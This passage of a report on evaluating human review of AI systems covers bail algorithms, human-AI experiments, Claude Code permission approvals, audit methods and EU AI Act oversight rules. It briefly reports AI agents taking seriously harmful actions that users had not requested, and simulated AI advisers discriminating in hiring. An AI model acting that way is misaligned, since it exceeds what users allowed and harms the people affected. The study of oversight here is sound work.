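Angelova and colleagues found that most judges would do better to follow the algorithm, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm would do worse than the judge. Much of this disagreement may come from how the studies handled the algorithm's threshold. Angelova and colleagues adjusted it to match each judge's release rate, so they compared only how well the judge and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the Wisconsin recommendations as they stood. The algorithm recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%, so following the algorithm was bound to result in more unnecessary bail unless it was much better than the judge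 at identifying who would offend. The London mammography study has the same problem, because its AI's threshold was set on the assumption that people would filter the flags.

The algorithms and the judges also differed. The city had developed its algorithm on local defendants and updated it several times. In Wisconsin, according to the preprint, the same judge decided cases with and without the score, and that judge may have been one of the minority who do well. The city results suggest that estimates from one or two reviewers can't be applied to a whole profession.

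### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 laboratory experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone, according to Martech Zone, which dates the experiments to between January 2020 and June 2023.

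Beating the better of the human and the AI is a demanding standard, and measuring a reviewer's marginal value requires only a comparison with the AI alone. More usefully, the result depended on which of the two was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, it did worse than the AI alone, so the human contribution was negative. MIT Sloan adds that combinations did well at creating content. The AI systems in these experiments are now several generations old, and AI has probably since overtaken people on many tasks, the condition under which human involvement did harm.

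A reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to do well (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*). In a typical experiment, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

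| | Results | Combination compared with the better of the two (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 |

Explanations may therefore help only people who can learn when to believe them. But the last row is based on 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the 74 papers randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways.

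### Overseers of a biased adviser

The European Union's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI that discriminates. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which used simulated hiring and lending decisions. According to the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part. Some received advice from an ordinary AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

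Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. With the fair AI, their decisions showed less gender bias, though some remained. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Low agreement does not prove that a review works. Agreement here was 55%, far below approval rates of 97% or 98%, but the overseers did not remove the discrimination, because they were no more likely to reject advice when it came from the biased AI. The task may also have been nearly impossible, since discrimination appears as a pattern over many loan applications and each participant saw only a few decisions at a time.

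Laboratory studies like this one are common because real hiring data are hard to get. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers on a University of Washington experiment, told HCAMag that getting such data is "almost impossible" (*Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*). That experiment also used simulated AI advice. Participants received no advice in the first round and neutral, moderately biased or severely biased advice in the others. NERDS (2026), introducing a new study of recruiters, says that comparisons of fairness between people, AI and the two together are still scarce.

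*Risk Assessment as Policy* examines real immigration detention decisions made with a tool that recommended whether to detain or release people. In June 2017, the tool stopped recommending release. If officers had been applying a steady standard of their own, they should then have overruled it far more often. The article reports that they did so only slightly more often, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. The reviewers mostly followed the change, although they could have overruled the tool.

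### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, have made approval a routine part of many programmers' work. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier figure of 93%.

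The 97% covers only requests that reach a person. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) summarises Anthropic's usage data:

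| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent can act without asking | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | 9% |

Experienced users seem to let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. But people who have completed 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after ten. An agent that doesn't stop to ask may also do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier, adds that some of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

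These figures lack nearly everything needed to estimate marginal value by the standards of screening research. Nobody checked which of the approved actions were harmful or which of the rejected ones were safe. Users see the agent's proposal before forming a view, so their judgements aren't blinded. The figures also include no comparison with similar sessions without required approvals.

Anthropic has since run an experiment that supplies some of this. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would have run if the tester had approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its "auto mode" classifier, an AI that decides which of the agent's actions to block. The published figures are enough to fill in the whole table.

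| Dangerous commands | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this paired study, every case has a known answer. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The classifier would add 800 catches to the testers' total, and the testers would add six to the classifier's. The testers did worse on the commands the classifier missed, catching 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

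Because the researchers planted the commands, they also know that both missed 110 of them. The capture-recapture method that failed on the English mammograms would have estimated only 35.

The testers became less attentive as they worked, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

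Anthropic doesn't report how often the experiment's testers and classifier blocked safe commands, so the results cover sensitivity but not specificity. A classifier that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 unsafe commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the unsafe commands.

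The experiment also helps interpret the 3% of requests that users reject. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and users catch 13.6% of those. Then about one rejection in 220 stops a dangerous command. The other rejections may still be useful, for example when the agent has misunderstood the task, but the rejection rate would be a poor measure of safety.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves and the percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if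 auto mode prevented no harmful actions.

Users scrutinise plans much more closely than permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants, which the agent may not know. Nobody has published data on whether the work turns out better after a user rejects a plan, so the rejection rate shows that users engage with plans but not how much they add.

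### Comparison with mammography

These results match the screening research in several respects. Seeing another opinion raised agreement both in Wisconsin and among English second readers, but there is no evidence that it improved decisions in either case. Reviewers also tended to miss the same things as the judge they were checking, and how often they disagreed was a poor guide to what they added.

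The clearest contrast is between second readers of mammograms, who found additional cancers in all three national programmes, and bail judges, most of whom made outcomes worse when they overruled the algorithm. The rules for combining decisions partly explain the difference. A second reader's flag leads to recall or arbitration, and the second reader can't alone cancel the first reader's flag. A bail judge's override replaces the recommendation, in either direction, and nobody else reviews the case before it takes effect.

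The tasks also differ, since a second reader looks for a cancer that is often already visible, while a bail judge predicts what a defendant will do months later. Mammogram readers did no better than the judges when their task was more like prediction. The London arbitration panels dismissed the AI's flags about as often for women whose cancer surfaced later as for women who stayed healthy. People may be much better at confirming what they can see than at improving on a statistical forecast.

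Reviewers can still make the wrong decision when the right answer is visible. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous, yet the testers approved 86% of them, whereas the American radiologists in the seeded-case study missed 30% of the cancers. A radiologist's job is to read mammograms and decide whom to recall, but a permission request interrupts a programmer who is trying to do something else.

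Feedback could also explain part of the gap. Mammogram readers can soon learn whether the women they recalled have cancer, and can practise on test sets. A bail judge may hear about released defendants who offend but can never learn that a detained one would have behaved well. This selective labels problem affects judges as well as researchers, and could teach judges to be too harsh. A programmer who approves a request nearly always sees nothing bad happen, which encourages too much leniency. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues fits this explanation, but confirming it would require experiments that vary the feedback.

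Information that the AI lacks seems to help only some reviewers. The better bail judges apparently used such information well, but the other judges had access to the same reports and did worse than the algorithm. The London panels often had earlier mammograms that the AI had not seen, but gained no visible advantage from them on future cancers.

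## How to evaluate human review of an AI system

An organisation can't tell from these studies what its own reviewers add, but it can measure that with much the same methods.

### Choosing the alternative

To measure the marginal value of its current review, an organisation first has to decide what it would do instead. It could let the AI's decisions take effect unchecked, review only some of them, or have a second AI check them. Full review can be better than no review and still be a poor choice if checking a fifth of the cases would catch most of the same errors.

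Sinha and Pandey (2026), who work for the accounting software company Docyt, estimated in *Knowing What You Know* how many corrections would be missed if people reviewed only some of an AI bookkeeping system's entries. In 541,621 reviews over six months, bookkeepers left 71% of the AI's entries unchanged. Sinha and Pandey trained a model to predict which entries a reviewer would confirm, then simulated sending people only the 20% least likely to be confirmed. Reviewers would have corrected 92.5% of those entries but missed 29.1% of the corrections made under full review. Choosing entries by the AI's own confidence would have missed 36.3%. However, the model predicts whether reviewers will change an entry, not whether the change is right, so it would also send them entries they tend to change wrongly.

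An AI system's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's.

The evidence on replacing a human reviewer with a second AI is mixed. Anthropic's classifier caught many more of the dangerous commands than its paid testers did. But *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, found that three AI reviewers' comments overlapped so much that together they raised only 3.1 distinct issues per paper, compared with 11.5 for three humans. A second AI may be a better substitute for a person when the question is narrow, such as whether a command is dangerous, than when the reviewer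 has to work out what could be wrong.

### Collecting the evidence

The software should log the AI's decision, and the version of the AI that made it, before the reviewer opens the case, so that evaluators can later reconstruct what would have happened without the reviewer. The log should also show whether each rejection took effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this a condition of effective review, since a reviewer adds nothing if their rejections don't change the outcome.

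Reviewers should judge a random subset of cases without seeing the AI's answer. If they disagree with the AI on 6% of these cases but change only 3% of the answers they do see, seeing the answer halves their disagreement. The subset has to be random because blinded cases may otherwise differ from the rest, just as the English centres that blinded their second readers may have differed from those that didn't. The software should also save each blind judgement before showing the AI's answer, because people sometimes abandon a correct answer when they see a wrong one.

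Experts then adjudicate a sample of the decisions that the reviewer changed and a random sample of those left alone. The unchanged decisions need checking even though nobody disputed them, because they include every AI mistake that the reviewer accepted. Adjudicators should receive both kinds mixed together, without knowing which verdict was the AI's, or they may side with the reviewer as a colleague. If the true outcome becomes known, it is better evidence than the adjudicators' opinion.

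Easier measures can be misleading. Sinha and Pandey counted a correction as right if no other reviewer later overturned it, and at least 98.5% met that standard. But this includes any corrections that nobody looked at again. Speed and consistency are no better as measures. Among reviewers who seldom revised their own decisions, a score based on these qualities ranked a group whose corrections survived 5.2% of the time above a group whose corrections survived 99.2% of the time. This contrast may be exaggerated. So few corrections were overturned overall that the low-survival group can have made only a small share of all corrections, perhaps a few per reviewer.

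For errors too rare to turn up in a sample, the organisation can use seeded cases, including some that look fine on the surface. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made the automatic checks fail, but when faulty code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and were still highly confident. A seeded test with only visible failures would have made them look like good reviewers.

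If mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, the organisation can also randomise. It can skip review in a random share of cases, which measures the effect of the whole process. Or it can review every case and choose at random whose verdict stands when the reviewer and the AI disagree, which needs far fewer cases. Hot and colleagues point out that when a trial of a whole process finds no difference, it doesn't show which step failed. Reviewers may have caught no errors, or they may have caught them and made changes that staff then ignored.

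The results should list corrections, harmful changes, joint misses and cost separately, because combining them into a single score requires a judgement about how much each one matters. The EDITH trial's ISRCTN registration similarly lists separate outcomes for arbitration, AI failures, workload, cost and readers' behaviour.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions a year and a reviewer changes 3,000 of them. The numbers in this example are invented, but the 97% approval rate matches the rate for Claude Code's permission requests. Experts check all 3,000 changes and find that 20% were right. They also check a random sample of 1,000 of the 97,000 unchanged decisions and find five errors, which implies about 485 errors among all 97,000.

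| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changed the decision | 600 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Reviewer left it alone | about 485 | about 96,515 | 97,000 |
| Total | about 1,085 | about 98,915 | 100,000 |

The reviewer catches 600 of about 1,085 errors, or 55%. This estimate is imprecise because the audit found only five missed errors. The 95% interval for the total number missed runs from roughly 157 to 1,132, so the reviewer could be catching anywhere from 35% to 79% of errors. An audit ten times as large that found 50 missed errors would narrow that range to 48% to 62%.

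Mistakes by the adjudicators could also distort the estimate. If they mislabeled one correct decision in 200 as an error, they would report about five errors per 1,000 decisions even if there were none. Someone else should therefore check each error they report.

The review lowers accuracy from 98.9% for the AI alone to 97.1% with the reviewer. But some errors may be worse than others. Suppose each correction stops a fraud, each harmful change blocks a legitimate payment, and reviewing costs £1 per decision, or £100,000 a year. The table applies the value formula from earlier.

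| Value of a correction | Harm from a wrong change | Total benefit | Total harm | Net value after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | £60,000 | £240,000 | −£280,000 |
| £500 | £100 | £300,000 | £240,000 | −£40,000 |
| £1,000 | £100 | £600,000 | £240,000 | +£260,000 |

The reviewer makes four harmful changes for each correction, so the changes do more good than harm only if the benefit of a correction is more than four times the harm from a wrong change. In the middle row, the changes do more good than harm, but the net benefit is less than the cost of the review.

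When the result is negative, arbitration can be an alternative to dropping the reviewer. This reviewer finds over half of the AI's errors but raises too many false alarms, a problem that arbitration addresses in screening. Suppose a second person checks the 3,000 disputed cases for £5 each and approves 500 of the corrections but only 400 of the harmful changes. The middle row then changes from a loss of £40,000 to a gain of £95,000.

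The 485 joint misses don't affect any of these sums, but a different kind of check could catch some of them. If each is a fraud worth £1,000 to stop, that check could gain up to £485,000 a year.

### Differences from mammography

Cancer screening suits this procedure unusually well because a reader chooses between two answers, and cancer registries eventually show who was right in most cases. Many other uses of AI lack one or both of these advantages.

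Some AI output, such as a draft of a doctor's notes, can be partly right. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the AI's words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The share of words changed is about as uninformative as an agreement rate, because edits differ in importance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often just rearranged or shortened the text, but also revised details such as drug doses, where a one-word change can matter a great deal.

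Even when the reviewer and the AI usually agree, evaluators can measure what the reviewer adds by defining what counts as an error and counting errors before and after review. *For the record*, a review of the research, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also notes that omissions are hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

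The count also needs a comparison with what people do unaided. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from the draft with the invention, only the least experienced left it in. When the same doctors wrote notes unaided for the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so many of the omissions would have occurred without the AI.

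Sometimes the correct decision never becomes known, as with detained defendants or rejected job applicants. Adjudicators can then say only whether they would have made the same choice, so the results should be reported as agreement with another person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) adds that fairness has several definitions that no decision process can satisfy all at once. Someone has to choose a definition before adjudicators can say whether a reviewer corrected an unfair decision.

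Reviewers may also have had less training and feedback than mammogram readers, and experience alone may not make up for this. Sinha and Pandey found that corrections bookkeepers made after 16 weeks were no more likely to survive than those they made in the first week. This is weak evidence, though, because 98.6% of the first-week corrections survived, which left almost no room for improvement.

An AI may also change between versions, and the same reviewer can add less to a better version. Suppose an update halves the AI's errors in the invented example, and the reviewer still catches 55% of them. Corrections fall from 600 to 300, but there are still about 2,400 harmful changes, because those come from doubting correct decisions. Only 11% of the reviewer's changes are now right. For the review to help overall, a correction must do more than eight times as much good as a wrong change does harm,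 up from four times before the update. An evaluation therefore applies only to the version tested. One aim of EDITH is to develop a way to monitor AI tools after a national rollout.

### Rare and extreme errors

Audits are much less useful for errors that are very rare and very harmful. If an error occurs at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

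If the audit of 1,000 of the 97,000 unchanged decisions found no catastrophic errors, the rate could still be as high as three per 1,000, or 291 errors among the 97,000. Even if all 100,000 decisions in a year were known to be free of catastrophes, the average could still be as high as three a year. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the organisation would need three million decisions without a catastrophe, which would take 30 years.

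Errors this rare can still determine whether a review is worthwhile. Suppose one AI decision in a million causes £10 million of damage and the reviewer would stop half of these errors. The review then prevents an average of £5 of damage per decision, or £500,000 a year. Including this benefit changes the first row of the table from a loss of £280,000 to a gain of £220,000, although about nine years in ten would contain no such error. If the true error rate is zero, the loss is still £280,000, and no affordable audit could distinguish a rate of zero from one in a million.

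Seeding can show how many catastrophic errors a reviewer would catch, but not how often the AI makes them. The rule of three applies here too, so a reviewer who catches all of 60 seeded errors might miss up to 5% of similar ones. Seeded errors also include only the kinds somebody thought of. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends also tracking near misses, which should be more common than disasters.

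The rule also assumes that cases are independent and that the error rate stays constant. A faulty update, or an attacker who finds a weakness, could cause hundreds of identical failures in a day after years without one.

### Accountability, deterrence and the power to stop a system

Counts of corrected decisions don't capture every reason for having a reviewer. For example, the reviewer may notice that the whole system has gone wrong and stop it. An organisation can test this by simulating a fault and measuring how long people take to react. If an AI handles 2,000 cases a day and a fault raises its error rate from 1% to 20%, each day of delay causes about 380 extra errors.

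Stopping such a fault may not require anyone to review every case. A person who checks a random 100 cases a day and catches half of the errors in them would find about ten on the first day of the fault, instead of the usual one or none. This benefit is a better argument for some human review than for checking everything. Drills can't fully show whether staff would dare to halt a real system when doing so costs their employer money, so *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends testing whether reviewers have authority and protection from their organisation, as well as time and expertise.

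People may submit fewer false claims if they expect a person to read them, but this deterrent effect is harder to measure. A study that compares decisions case by case misses it because it only includes claims that were submitted. An organisation could instead introduce human review at randomly chosen offices, announce it publicly, and compare the claims submitted there with those submitted at other offices. This would require many offices, and news of the review might spread to the offices without it.

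Accountability means someone can explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. Parts of this can be measured, such as how long appeals take and whether a different person re-examines the case. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of appeals, because people may not know they can appeal or may fear the consequences.

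Measurement can't settle other questions of accountability. Some people believe that a human being should decide whether someone goes to jail or loses a benefit, even if an AI would make fewer mistakes. An evaluation can still show how many more wrong decisions would result from following that view. In the invented example, there would be 1,800 more a year.

Adding a human reviewer can also make accountability worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can become scapegoats for failures they had no real power to prevent. Measuring catch rates gives reviewers some protection, because it is hard to blame one person for missing a kind of error that most reviewers miss in seeded tests.

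### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively, and their oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The table pairs each ability that the article requires of overseers with a measurement that would help show whether they have it.

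| Overseers must be able to | A relevant measurement |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect anomalies | Share of seeded errors caught |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Difference between blind and ordinary judgements |
| Interpret the output correctly | Accuracy on test cases with known answers |
| Disregard or override the output | Share of changes that are right, and whether they take effect |
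| Stop the system safely | Reaction time in drills |

A reviewer could have all five abilities and still make decisions worse overall. The reviewer in the invented example overrides the AI 3,000 times a year, which an inspector might take as proof of active oversight.

Article 14 may not require a person to review each decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets it as requiring that a human can override the system, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that an overseer can intervene without being involved in every case. On that interpretation, reviewing a sample and keeping the power to stop the system might be enough if the oversight is effective.

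The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

Two-person verification resembles double reading but has a different effect. Both people must confirm the AI's match, so the second person can prevent false identifications but can't find anyone the AI failed to match.

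The benefit also depends on how independent the two people are. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 1%, but if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both will confirm 5.5%. Article 14 uses the word "separately" but does not explicitly require that the second person be unaware of the first one's answer. Each might also rely on the other to be careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their method for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be blurred between two designated overseers.

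None of these obligations applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, sets two starting dates for the high-risk rules. They will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

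### Proposals for testing oversight

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that its overseers have been trained. Alternatively, researchers can run an empirical test, in which they watch overseers at work and record which errors they catch and whether their overrides are right. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one can approve oversight that doesn't work. Tests are expensive, their results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them.

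Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But testing only in those cases would miss a review that clearly passes the checklist and still does harm, like the one in the invented example. Testing randomly chosen organisations would give some chance of finding such cases.

Several proposals since then lie between the two approaches. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) stays close to a checklist, with items such as confirming that an operator can take control and that the system keeps records. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, goes further. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a voluntary self-assessment that includes these measures:

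- inserting simulated anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond
- periodically testing operators' decisions without the system's help
- recording and analysing every override
- auditing a sample of the decision logs, for example 10%
- re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes

In the invented example, a 10% sample would include about 9,700 of the unchanged decisions, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about seven percentage points. The checklist also includes a question about whether the organisation measures how oversight affects the quality of its decisions. That effect is close to marginal value, but the checklist gives no method for measuring it.

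*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes similar indicators, including how often reviewers record a judgement before they see the AI's. It also compares the reviewer's override rate with the AI's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides an AI that makes mistakes isn't really reviewing it. Never overriding is a reasonable warning sign, but matching rates don't show that the reviewer is correcting the AI's mistakes. In the example, a reviewer could change 1.1% of the decisions, the same as the AI's error rate, and be wrong every time.

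*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) focuses on errors that get past review. It proposes that companies using AI for research and development log whether a person reviewed each output, when any defect was found and how severe it was. Because defects found after review are joint misses, these records would show how many joint misses were eventually found, but not how many good outputs reviewers made worse.

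Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe, which is close to a definition of marginal value. They leave open how to evaluate it. According to *LAAF* (2026), most independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have used simulated conditions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study by Ben Green that compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies called for. An approval queue in the book author's own system, designed to reserve certain decisions for a human, also failed when the author audited it.
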